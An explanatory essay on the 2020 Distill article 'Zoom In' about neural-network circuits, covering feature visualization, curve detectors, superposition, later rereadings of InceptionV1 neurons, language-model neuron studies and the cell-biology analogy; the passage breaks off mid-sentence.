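# "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (2020): its origin, its comparison with cell biology and its three claims about neural networks

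## What is "Zoom In", and what earlier work did it grow out of?

*Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits* (2020) is an essay about how to study the inside of an artificial neural network. Six researchers at the AI company OpenAI, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata, Ludwig Schubert, Gabriel Goh, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter, published it on 10 March 2020 in Distill, an online journal of machine learning. They proposed starting with single neurons and even single connections, much as biologists turned to cells once they had microscopes. Most work on explaining neural networks at the time aimed instead at a simple account of a whole network's behaviour.

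"Zoom In" presents its proposal as three claims, which it calls "deliberately speculative". The first is that neural networks consist of features, which people can rigorously study and understand. The second is that weights connect these features into circuits, which people can also study and understand. The third is that analogous features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks.

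Research of this kind is now called mechanistic interpretability. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei dates its early era to 2014–2020, when it dealt with image networks, and counts Olah, with whom he later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, among the first to attempt it systematically. "Zoom In" came out at the end of that era. Much of what it takes for granted comes from three earlier Distill articles that Olah and Schubert both worked on.

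### Neurons, features and circuits

The essay's main examples come from InceptionV1, or GoogLeNet, an image classifier that won the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet challenge (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*). Its input is a photograph, represented by red, green and blue values for each pixel. Its output is a probability for each of 1,000 classes, such as "Labrador retriever" or "fireboat". Layers of neurons connect the input to the output, with each layer computed from the one before.

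A neuron is a small piece of arithmetic. It takes the numbers that neurons in the previous layer put out, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products. A function called ReLU (rectified linear unit) then turns a negative total into zero and leaves a positive total alone. With inputs a₁, a₂, … and weights w₁, w₂, …, and leaving aside a constant that the neuron also adds, the output is

max(0, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …).

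This output is the neuron's activation, and the neuron "fires" when its activation is high. An earlier neuron excites a later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Training, not an engineer, sets the weights by adjusting them little by little, over very many labelled photographs, towards values that give the right classes.

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same neuron at every position of the image. A neuron that fires for a curve will therefore fire wherever the curve appears. At each position the neuron takes in only a patch of the previous layer, so the connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, five by five for instance, with one weight for each relative position. The grid can hold spatial information. For example, one neuron in the middle of InceptionV1 fires for cars, and it is excited by windows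 in the upper part of its patch and wheels in the lower part. Neurons in later layers respond to more elaborate things. *Feature Visualization* (2017), a Google Research blog post, describes a progression from edges to textures, patterns and parts of objects.

At any one position, the activations of a layer's neurons can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons. The simplest case is a single neuron, where that neuron has a weight of one and all the others have a weight of zero.

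Olah and colleagues define a feature as a scalar function of the input, which in their practice means a direction and very often a single neuron. This definition is loose, since any random mixture of neurons would satisfy it. The first claim relies on a narrower term in their glossary, the meaningful feature, which genuinely responds to a property that can be put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear, though perhaps noisily. A circuit is a set of features plus the weights between them. The circuits they study often have fewer than a dozen features. The weight between two single neurons in adjacent layers can be read directly from the network, but the weight between two directions n₁ and n₂ has to be computed as n₁Wn₂ᵀ, where W is the table of all weights from one layer to the next.

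### Drawing what a neuron responds to

A weight, such as 0.3 from neuron 112 to neuron 379, means little unless one knows what both neurons respond to. To find this out, "Zoom In" relies most on feature visualization. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert set out the version it uses in *Feature Visualization* (2017), when the basic idea was already eight years old.

The procedure starts with an image of random noise. One runs the image through the network and records the chosen neuron's activation. Because the network is differentiable nearly everywhere, one can also compute, for each pixel, how fast the activation would rise or fall if that pixel's value increased slightly. These rates together form the gradient. One then changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation and repeats, for 2,560 steps in most of the 2017 images. The weights stay fixed and only the image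 changes, which is the reverse of training.

This plain method doesn't work, because it produces an image that activates the neuron strongly but is full of meaningless speckle (high-frequency noise, in which values change sharply from one pixel to the next). Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did not fully understand why. They traced part of the speckle to the places where the network skips positions or pools several into one, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. They also thought it was closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a classifier.

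Two techniques made the pictures legible. The first was to alter the image before every step. They jittered it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to five per cent, rotated it by up to five degrees and jittered it again. Speckle that depends on an exact alignment of pixels loses its effect under these changes, but shapes such as curves and eyes survive them.

The second restraint is to change the coordinates in which the climb takes place. One describes the image as a sum of waves, from broad gradations down to pixel-fine ripples, and adjusts the strength of each wave rather than each pixel. This is called the Fourier parameterization. Photographs carry most of their energy in the broad waves, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert scaled the coordinates to even this out, so that a step of a given size changes the image's broad structure more than its fine grain. They also removed the correlations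 between colours. These changes alter which direction is steepest but not which images count as peaks. They admitted that it was hard to tell whether the change only speeds up the climb or also leads it to different peaks.

An optimized image can help separate what makes a neuron fire from what merely occurs alongside it, which is hard to do by searching a large collection of photographs. Suppose the photographs that most activate a neuron all show boats on water. The neuron may respond to hulls, water or the horizon, and the photographs cannot separate these because they occur together. Everything in an optimized image is there because it raised the activation, so if a hull appears without water, the hull is the more likely cause. This is also why the researchers kept their restraints weak. Others had made far more realistic pictures by adding a second network that had learned what photographs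 look like, but then nobody can tell whether a given detail came from the neuron or from the second network.

Optimized images also have a weakness, because each shows only one extreme case. For one neuron, the optimized image looked like the tops of dogs' heads, with eyes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then made several images at once, adding a term to the objective that favoured images that differed from one another. Some of the new images had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron responded mostly to fur texture. The photographs supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. So the two methods work best when used to check each other.

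Later work has made the pictures seem less reliable than they did in 2017. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues found in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) that networks process such synthetic images along largely different paths from natural ones. The Fourier parameterization also works less well in deeper modern networks, where high frequencies eventually return, according to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025).

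### What the 2017 article left open

Once they had pictures of every neuron in InceptionV1, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could ask whether single neurons were the right things to look at. Earlier results conflicted. Szegedy and colleagues had found in 2013 that random directions seemed just as meaningful as single neurons, while Bau, Zhou and colleagues had found in 2017 that single neurons were interpretable more often than random directions. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons did. Combinations of neurons could make sense too. When they added a neuron for black-and-white images to a neuron for mosaics, the visualization showed a black-and-white mosaic.

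But some neurons responded to what *Feature Visualization* calls "strange mixtures of ideas", including one that fired for both animal faces and car bodies. The three concluded from this that neurons are not necessarily the right units for understanding a network. They had no better unit to propose, writing that "we have almost no clue how to select meaningful directions", and they were not sure that particularly meaningful directions existed.

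Olah and colleagues were much more confident in the first claim of "Zoom In" than they had been in 2017. They now held that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, that features correspond to directions, and that the typical neuron is understandable. By their own account, they had spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons in the meantime. That is a reason to trust neurons more, but it doesn't settle how to choose directions, and they had made little headway on that question. They still worked mainly with single neurons, and for the mixed ones they hoped that someone would find a way to "unfold" a network into pure features.

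### From attribution to weights

The 2017 pictures showed what neurons respond to. They did not show how the neurons connect to what the network does in practice, as Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) wrote in a blog post titled *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. The next article, which has the same title (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018), tried to close this gap by combining existing techniques.

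They began with what they called a semantic dictionary. They ran a photograph through the network, sorted the neurons that fired at a given position by activation, and showed each neuron's visualization in place of its number. "Neuron 538 fired a little bit" became "the floppy ear detector fired". They preferred pictures to verbal labels because labels lose detail. GoogLeNet, for example, has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in how long and droopy the ear is and in what surrounds it.

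Attribution comes next. It estimates how much a neuron contributed to a result. Their version multiplies the neuron's activation, a, by the rate at which the result, y, changes with that activation, giving a × ∂y/∂a. For a photograph of a Labrador, this can estimate how much the floppy-ear detector raised the score for "Labrador retriever". The result can also be the activation of a neuron in a later layer, so the same calculation can trace how one hidden layer feeds the next.

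A photograph produces thousands of activations, too many for anyone to take in, so they also grouped them. They put the activations in a table, with a row for each position in the image and a column for each neuron, and used non-negative matrix factorization to approximate the table with a handful of groups of neurons that tend to fire together. The groups fit only that photograph and the next one needs new groups, so this was at best a local answer to the 2017 question of how to choose directions. The year after, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues tried a broader approach. They collected activations from a million photographs, one position from each, and visualized averages of similar ones, which gave a map of the combinations of neurons that actually occur. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* compares neurons to letters and these combinations to words. But the map depends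 on which photographs go into it, and it too leaves out how the network computes the combinations.

The passage of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* that mattered most for "Zoom In" is a remark about attribution in its section on trust. By 2018, other researchers had shown that many attribution methods were unreliable, and when a result depends on interactions between its inputs, there may be no single right way to divide the credit among them. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues thought attribution was still sound between adjacent layers, because the mapping there is "essentially linear".

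The formula for a neuron shows why, and how small the remaining step from attribution to circuits was. A firing neuron in the next layer has activation b = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … (again leaving aside the constant). The rate at which b rises with a₁ is w₁, so the attribution from the first neuron is w₁a₁, and the attributions from all the inputs add up to b. The activation a₁ changes with every photograph, while the weight w₁ stays fixed. Keeping only the weight therefore turns an explanation of one response to one photograph into a statement about the network that holds for any input.

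Many neurons in InceptionV1, including the curve detectors, receive their input through an intermediate layer that compresses the signal into fewer channels. Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights together to get the grids they show, and they acknowledge that this ignores one ReLU.

### From the first attempts to the Circuits thread

Olah was interested in the mechanisms inside neural networks before the essay's team existed. In the abstract for a talk in MIT CSAIL's *HCI Seminar*, written before moving from Google Brain to OpenAI to start an interpretability team, Olah asked what networks detect, how they implement these detectors, and how the detectors fit together to produce the network's overall behaviour.

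According to the essay's contribution note, Olah first tried to explain neurons by their weights in 2018 and built several tools to do so. Goh extended the work, described the mechanisms behind several neurons, and found the first of what the group later called motifs, patterns that recur across circuits. In this motif, negative weights make a neuron more specialized. Cammarata then studied much larger and deeper circuits, characterized the curve detectors in detail, and made the connection to systems biology. Schubert analysed a family of neurons that respond to a change from coarse to fine texture. Petrov and Carter built infrastructure with Schubert and Cammarata. Olah wrote most of the text, and Cammarata revised it and helped develop the framing. Alexander Mordvintsev, a co-author in 2017 and 2018, is not one of the essay's six authors, but they credit Mordvintsev's early explorations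 as the basis of all their work on InceptionV1.

By 2020 InceptionV1 was six years old and no longer anywhere near the best classifier. The group stayed with it partly because the visualizations and software already existed, and several members had been looking at the same neurons for years. With about 10,000 neurons, the network was also large enough to do something impressive and small enough that a group of people could hope to go through it neuron by neuron. A third reason may have been that it seemed easy to read. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues had chosen it for their demonstrations in 2018 because its neurons seemed "unusually semantically meaningful", and they were still trying to find out why the neurons were like that. The group expected the claims in *Zoom In* to hold for networks in general, but the main examples came from a network that some members had already singled out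 for its readability. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata calls InceptionV1 the early field's "model organism".

Olah presented the ideas in public about five months before the essay came out, in a keynote on 21 October 2019 at VISxAI, a workshop on visualization and AI in Vancouver. The programme of the host conference, IEEE VIS (2019), lists the talk as "Zoom in: Features and Circuits as the Basic Unit of Neural Networks". In the abstract, Olah already discussed the microscope and asked whether deep learning was on the verge of a similar transition. Features and circuits are in the title, but the third claim, that the same ones recur across networks, is in neither the title nor the abstract. Olah also gave informal versions of the talk at the research institutes MILA and Vector, at the Redwood Center for Neuroscience and at a private workshop.

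The essay opened the Circuits thread, a series in Distill that was also an experiment in publishing. A single circuit, or one small family of neurons, is too little for a normal machine learning paper, so the thread collected short articles on such subjects. It also invited critical comments from experts in neighbouring fields and ran through an open Slack channel where anyone could propose a contribution. Its contents were meant to be read as early, exploratory research. The thread grew to nine articles, and the first ones after the essay concentrated on the five earliest layers of InceptionV1, which hold 1,056 neurons. The essay only sketches a few examples as evidence because later articles were to examine them in detail.

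## What evidence did it give for features and circuits, and has it held up?

"Zoom In" claims first that features, which correspond to directions, are "the fundamental unit of neural networks", and second that weights connect features into circuits. It holds that both features and circuits "can be rigorously studied and understood". Olah and colleagues meant the two claims both as descriptions of networks and as advice on how to study them.

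Many researchers doubted the first claim in 2020. Some had published work suggesting that image networks rely mainly on texture, on local structure, or on patterns too faint for people to perceive. Others thought that networks had some features people could understand but depended more on ones they couldn't, or that researchers had misinterpreted the neurons that seemed understandable. For example, a neuron that fires for photographs of dogs may be responding to fur. Olah and colleagues found that people often lacked the words to distinguish an object detector from a detector for a texture that correlates with the object. They responded to these doubts by examining a few neurons very closely.

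### Seven arguments about curves

The best case in "Zoom In" is a family of neurons in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. Each neuron fires for curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, at one orientation. Curves lie between edges, which nearly everyone agreed that networks detect, and things like ears and faces, which many people doubted they detect.

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. First, feature visualization reliably produces a curve for each neuron, which points to a causal link. Second, photographs that make a neuron fire strongly contain curves at the expected orientation, and those that make it fire moderately tend to contain less perfect curves or curves turned slightly away from that orientation. Third, they drew artificial curves with varying orientation, curvature and background. The neurons fired only near their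 own orientation, and didn't fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. Fourth, as they rotated a photograph that made one detector fire, that detector's activation gradually fell and the detector for the next orientation began to fire.

The remaining three arguments depend on weights. The weights into a curve detector implement a method for detecting curves. The group saw no sign that they also make it fire for something else, though there were many small weights whose role they didn't understand. The later neurons that use the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, which detecting curves should help them recognize. Finally, the group replaced all the learned weights with ones set by hand, following their account of how the detector works, and the handmade neurons behaved much like the originals. This is probably the hardest of the seven arguments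 to explain away, because a wrong account would be unlikely to produce a working copy.

As Olah and colleagues acknowledged, this evidence doesn't rule out that curve detectors also respond, rarely or weakly, to something other than curves. A rare cause may not appear in the photographs people inspect. Weak responses may also matter, because a later neuron adds up many inputs, and several weak ones can add up to a strong one.

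### Reading an algorithm off the weights

An invented example shows how weights can amount to a method for detecting curves. An early, less refined curve detector supplies 25 activations, one for each cell of a five-by-five patch. The full curve detector has a weight of +0.4 on the five cells that lie along an arc and −0.05 on the other twenty. It also adds a constant, the bias, of −0.7. If the early detector fires at 1 in the five cells along the arc and nowhere else, the total is

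5 × 0.4 − 0.7 = 1.3.

Now suppose the early detector fires along a straight line that shares two cells with the arc and crosses three others. The total is

2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.05 − 0.7 = 0.65 − 0.7 = −0.05,

and ReLU turns this into 0. The neuron fires for the arc and not for the line, and anyone who knows what the early detector responds to can work this out from the weights without running a photograph through the network.

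The real weights have a similar layout. The positive weights from an early curve detector to a full one of the same orientation form a curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. Early detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit the full detector at every point along the curve. When the two orientations differ slightly, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve where the match is better. The whole pattern rotates from one full curve detector in the family to the next.

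The published grids leave out the ReLU, which sets any negative intermediate total to zero before the network passes it on. The multiplied grid passes on the negative amount instead, so it can show an early neuron having an effect that it has only some of the time.

### Dog heads from two sides

Olah and colleagues also described a four-layer circuit for dog heads, as evidence that people can understand the later layers and not only simple features such as curves. For three of those layers, InceptionV1 has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. At each step the pathways inhibit each other, which sharpens the contrast. They then converge on neurons that fire for a head facing either way. The group called this pattern "unioning over cases".

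Position matters here too, so a neuron for a head with a neck, for example, responds to the head only on the correct side. The group found this striking because the network could have used a much cruder solution, with a neuron that fires for any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. But "Zoom In" also mentions that parts of a head influence the later detectors more directly, without passing through the left and right pathways, so the circuit it describes is only part of the mechanism. It leaves the obvious test, editing the weights to see whether the neurons change as predicted, for a later article.

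### Cats, cars and superposition

Some neurons responded to several seemingly unrelated things. The best known is 4e:55, the 2017 neuron for animal faces and car bodies, which Olah and colleagues now described as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They rejected the idea that these things might have something in common, because feature visualization showed eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature".

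Another example suggested how such neurons form. The car detector in layer mixed4c, which combines windows above with wheels below, seemed to respond only to cars. The next layer spread the car signal over a number of neurons that seemed to be mainly dog detectors, rather than using it to build a better car detector. Because the network had a pure car neuron before it mixed cars with other things, the group concluded that the mixing was "in some sense, deliberate".

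They called this superposition and thought it saved neurons for more important tasks. A layer of n neurons has room for only n directions at exact right angles, so that each can be read without interference from the others. But if a little overlap is allowed, the number of available directions grows exponentially with n. In 500 dimensions, two directions picked at random typically overlap by only four or five per cent. This overlap does little harm as long as the features seldom occur together. Cars and dogs rarely occupy the same spot in a photograph, so a later layer could still distinguish which of them had activated the dog neurons.

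Superposition makes weights much harder to read. If two connected neurons each have five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, one for each pair of meanings. The weight alone doesn't show which of them the network uses.

Researchers therefore looked for better units to study than neurons, such as the features found by sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from many more features than the layer has neurons, with only a few features active at once. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reported that this method found additional curve detectors in InceptionV1, which filled gaps among the known ones, and split some polysemantic neurons into purer features. So even in the early layers, where single neurons are easiest to interpret, some features may be directions that no one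 neuron represents, as the first claim allows.

### A co-author's rereading

In October 2026 Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, announced that the group had misread both examples.

On this account, the neuron 4e:55 does respond to something that cats and cars share, which DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay, describes as a sharp V shape that opens outwards. Fox faces and some flames and jets of water also have this shape and make the neuron fire, while soft, round shapes inhibit it. Another Chinese report, 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, explains the mistake. Optimization can exploit any feature that raises the activation, and because ImageNet has so many pictures of cats and dogs, whiskers and fur appeared in the optimized images. The new visualizations stay closer to the way activations build up for real images.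 Cammarata's team also checked what inhibits a neuron most, not just what excites it.

If this is right, the first claim is stronger than Olah and colleagues believed, because 4e:55, their standard example of a meaningless mixture, has a meaning after all. It would also weaken confidence in their method, since they had rejected a shared feature based on feature visualization and considered visualization plus photographs "already quite a strong argument". Their evidence for the curve detectors also included artificial images, rotation and three arguments from weights, so the mistake about 4e:55 casts much less doubt on that case.

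It's unclear whether the V shape accounts for the cat legs, which neither Chinese report includes among its V-shaped examples. Anyone looking for a V can also find one easily in many pictures. A better test would be to draw a bare V, with no fur or metal, and measure how strongly the neuron fires.

The car circuit has also been reinterpreted. According to 雷峰网, the supposed dog detectors respond to objects that face the camera and are symmetrical from side to side. Many of the training photographs show dogs, so the optimized images came out as dogs. A car seen from the front has the same property, and its signal continues into later circuits for classifying cars. Superposition requires a later neuron that recovers the car from the combination of dog neurons the car activates, and Cammarata now reports that "nothing reads that combination". The car circuit is also the only one of its kind that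 Cammarata has seen or knows to have been published. The car's signal in that layer may be an arbitrary code that only a later neuron matched to it could use, or a set of properties that cars and dogs share.

### Blaming the architecture

Two examples can't explain a whole layer. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, and Cammarata attributes this to faults in the network's design. In a network of the same size, trained on the same data but with improvements that later became standard, 99 to 100 per cent of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. According to DeepTech深科技, this network was ConvNeXt. Its improvements include residual connections, which let a signal bypass a layer. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had neurons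 for specific cars.

However, these results come from redesigned networks. When Cammarata retrained the original architecture, its late layers were still messy. The least interpretable neurons appeared to respond to several related things, which is better than a random mix, but the 2014 network is still not easy to interpret.

Cammarata also tested superposition by cutting layer 3b, which contains the curve detectors, from 480 neurons to ten and retraining the network from scratch. If a network packs unrelated features together when it runs short of neurons, it should have done so here. But 雷峰网 reports that all ten neurons were interpretable and that each responded to a wider range of features. One of them, for curves and rings, combined what had been ten detectors for different angles. This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons needn't produce arbitrary mixtures. However, superposition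 works well only when features seldom occur together, and curves, lines and textures often occur together in photographs. Superposition was therefore less likely in this early layer, and the same cut in a layer that detects animals and vehicles would be a harder test.

Cammarata's alternative explanation for mixed neurons is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron grows offshoots during training, as a branch does. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, though a long enough chain can connect almost anything. 雷峰网 illustrates the idea with a neuron that starts with rapeseed flowers and comes to include broccoli. Even if such a neuron's meanings share a history, someone reading the weights into it would still have to separate them.

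### The return to neurons in language models

Most of the argument in late 2026 was about language models. Their neurons can output both positive and negative values, and Cammarata counts each sign separately, as a "pole". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable in an older model. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the models, tools and standards differ. Cammarata also warns that the share depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as "one thing".

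Predictions are more informative than such labels. DeepTech深科技 describes a test of 200 random neurons in which AI agents used a written description of each neuron to compose new examples that should make it fire and similar ones that should not. Among the descriptions that could be assessed, 76 per cent of the examples meant to make the neuron fire did so strongly, compared with 11 per cent of the others.

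In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture of experts, so only some blocks of neurons, the "experts", run on each token (a word or piece of a word). When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' activations, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also gave a second model written descriptions of neurons, and it distinguished passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, so in a stricter test they switched a neuron off and substituted activations simulated from its description. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, this repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are polysemantic.

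Groups outside Goodfire have also gone back to neurons. Earlier in 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, cite "Zoom In" among the reasons the field moved away from neurons. They examined what neurons add to the model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer. By the 2020 definition this neuron might well count as polysemantic, since it fires for unrelated inputs. Because Shone and Dunlap measured contributions to the output, their low figure is compatible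 with a great many such neurons.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons work about as well as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour, but are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Objections

*Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes an MIT Technology Review article that collected some blunt replies to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work. Hilton's figure and the 90 per cent can both be true, because someone can know when a neuron fires without knowing what the network computes with it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting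 but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

A more technical challenge came from inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which extended the sparsity test to 23 open models. It measured how many neurons each model needs on each token to hold the rise in loss at 2.9 per cent. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share fell with size from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Tigges and colleagues had left an always-active expert in their model untouched, and when inneratom-ai counted it, the share of active neurons they had kept rose from 7.8 to about 18 per cent. A model is hardly "clean" in practice if 286,000 neurons have to be traced for every token. But the study did not measure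 whether people can understand the neurons, and its test of the 90 per cent figure is still to come.

Even if Cammarata succeeded completely on the two old examples, that wouldn't rule out superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition if, for example, the features are at right angles to one another but don't line up with single neurons. The car circuit was one proposed instance of superposition, and the general hypothesis has other theoretical and experimental support, as DeepTech深科技 notes. Sparse autoencoders also remain in use, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presented a new variant in June.

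### How far one network can carry the claims

The 2020 evidence strongly supports a modest version of both claims, that some neurons in a working image network have meanings people can check and that the weights between some of them make sense. One thoroughly examined case, such as the curve detectors, is enough to show that this is possible.

The first claim goes much further, calling features "the fundamental unit of neural networks". Supporting that requires knowing what most neurons are like. Olah and colleagues offered thousands of hours of experience and a few examples they understood well, but no success rate for a random sample of neurons. Some of them had also singled out this network earlier because it seemed unusually easy to understand, and even there they could not make sense of the last layer.

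Cammarata's retraining results add a reason for caution that nobody had in 2020. If changing the architecture, but not the data or size, makes an almost illegible last layer legible, then legibility depends partly on design. Both the good and the bad results from InceptionV1 may therefore fail to carry over to other networks. One of the bad results, a single car circuit in that 2014 image classifier, helped persuade much of the field to stop studying neurons directly.

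Random samples of neurons from several language models support a general claim better, but those models have public weights. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) expects at least some of the Goodfire methods to transfer to the leading companies' own models. The architectures of those models are secret, and nobody outside the companies can check whether the methods transfer.

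## Why did the authors compare neural networks with living cells, and do the same features recur across networks?

The third claim of "Zoom In" is that analogous features and circuits form in different networks, so findings about one network should carry over to others. Olah and colleagues had less evidence for this claim than for the other two. But their comparison between neural networks and living things relies on it, because a general science of cells would hardly be possible if every species had its own kind of cell.

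### From microscopes to cell biology

The essay opens by describing how microscopes let people see cells and how X-ray crystallography helped them see the structure of DNA. According to Olah and colleagues, these tools gave scientists new objects to study, as well as making existing science more precise. New fields grew up around those objects, and cell biology, for example, became a science of its own rather than a more careful kind of zoology. They suggested that feature visualization might be a similar tool for neural networks, though they expected a more modest change.

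This is a reason to look closely at neurons, but not much evidence that doing so will be useful. All the examples are successes, and science doesn't always advance by studying smaller things. A physicist can predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume without following individual molecules. Perhaps the behaviour of a network is also easier to understand at a larger scale.

Some interpretability researchers worried that others considered their work too qualitative to be science. At the end of the essay, Olah and colleagues answered that the discovery of cells was a qualitative result too. By their account, microscopes "seem to have languished" for around fifty years until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell.

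Robert Hooke published *Micrographia* in 1665, and Theodor Schwann published an early form of cell theory 174 years later, in 1839. Hooke drew the empty walls of dead cork cells, and his drawing didn't show that all living things consist of cells. The history supports the point that pictures can start a science. It also suggests that the theory may come generations after the pictures, and it doesn't establish whether a particular set of pictures will lead to one.

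### A precedent that was one-third wrong

Olah and colleagues modelled their three claims on Schwann's three claims about cells, which they quote from a textbook summary whose original source they couldn't find. According to the summary, Schwann claimed that the cell is the unit of structure, physiology and organization in living things, that it is both a distinct entity and a building block of organisms, and that cells arise by "free-cell formation", much as crystals do.

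Free-cell formation was the idea that new cells condense out of a formless fluid, without a parent cell. In the 1850s Robert Remak and Rudolf Virchow replaced it with the modern rule that every cell comes from the division of an earlier one. The other two claims survive in modern biology, but "Zoom In" calls this one "horribly wrong".

Schwann's mistake about where cells come from was part of the comparison's appeal. Olah and colleagues called their own claims "deliberately speculative" because they saw value in stating a strong version of an idea that may be true, even if it later proves false. Saying that networks have some understandable parts would have been safer, but testing that claim would not have taught anyone much. Schwann's other two claims also held up despite his mistake. Similarly, features and circuits could be real in each network even if they never recurred in another.

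The claims were also meant as advice about how to study networks. If most neurons turned out to be impossible to interpret, a defender could still say that it is useful to treat features as the fundamental unit. That advice could also be shown to be bad, though more slowly, if people who studied features for years were no better at predicting or repairing networks than people who ignored them. The looseness of the word "direction" probably does more to protect the first claim from refutation, because someone who can't make sense of single neurons can always look for better combinations of them, as much of the field did.

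### When the network is the microscope

Olah also used the microscope in a comparison different from the one in "Zoom In". *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 blog post by someone who had discussed the subject with him at length, describes an idea called microscope AI. People would train a network to predict data, then use interpretability tools to learn about the world by examining the network. They would then decide for themselves what to do, instead of building an AI agent that acts on its own. The post contrasts Google Translate, which is useful for its output, with an imagined interface to all the linguistic knowledge inside Google Translate.

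"Zoom In" uses visualization as a microscope for studying neural networks, whereas microscope AI uses a network to study the world. According to the post, Olah thought microscope AI was unlikely to compete with agents and was mostly betting on other benefits of interpretability, such as checking a model for problems before release.

Microscope AI depends on features recurring even more than the essay's own programme does. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on data about a disease. Before treating a circuit in that model as an account of the disease, researchers should check that it reappears when the model is retrained from other random starting weights, because it may be an artefact of a single training run.

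### What depends on the third claim

Olah and colleagues ask the reader to imagine that every species had cells with completely different organelles and proteins. Biologists might then study the cells of only a few important species instead of cells in general.

If universality is true in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look up what they find in each new network. If it is mostly false, they would have to focus on a handful of models that matter to society "and hope they stop changing every year". If the truth is in between, some lessons would transfer, but researchers would have to learn others again for each model. Olah and colleagues therefore thought circuits research could continue even if universality were false, but would be very different.

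"Zoom In" begins its case for recurring features with the widely accepted finding that the first layer of an image network trained on photographs reliably learns Gabor filters, which respond to small patches of stripes at a particular angle. If later layers also contain meaningful features, it would be natural for the same ones to form across networks and to connect in the same ways.

Earlier researchers had found highly correlated neurons in different networks, but correlated neurons need not represent the same feature. A fur detector in one network and a dog detector in another will be correlated, because both fire for most photographs of dogs, but only the first will fire for a fur coat. To establish universality, Olah and colleagues wanted researchers to characterize several features carefully, find them in many models, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each.

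The authors called their own evidence anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, which are image classifiers with different architectures. They had also seen a couple of low-level features in models trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet. They suspected that the same features recur across networks, but didn't know whether these low-level features were the exception or the rule.

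### High-low frequency detectors

High-low frequency detectors made a better test than curve detectors because the team hadn't expected them. These neurons respond to fine, dense detail on one side and a smooth or coarse pattern on the other. One fires, for example, where the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head meet a blurred background. Detecting this contrast seems to be one of several ways the network finds the edges of objects.

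*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), a later article in the Circuits thread, describes fifteen of them in one early layer of InceptionV1. Their input comes mainly from two groups of neurons in the layer before, one for fine textures and one for coarse. If F and C stand for the amounts of fine and coarse texture on each side, a detector for fine detail on the left computes roughly

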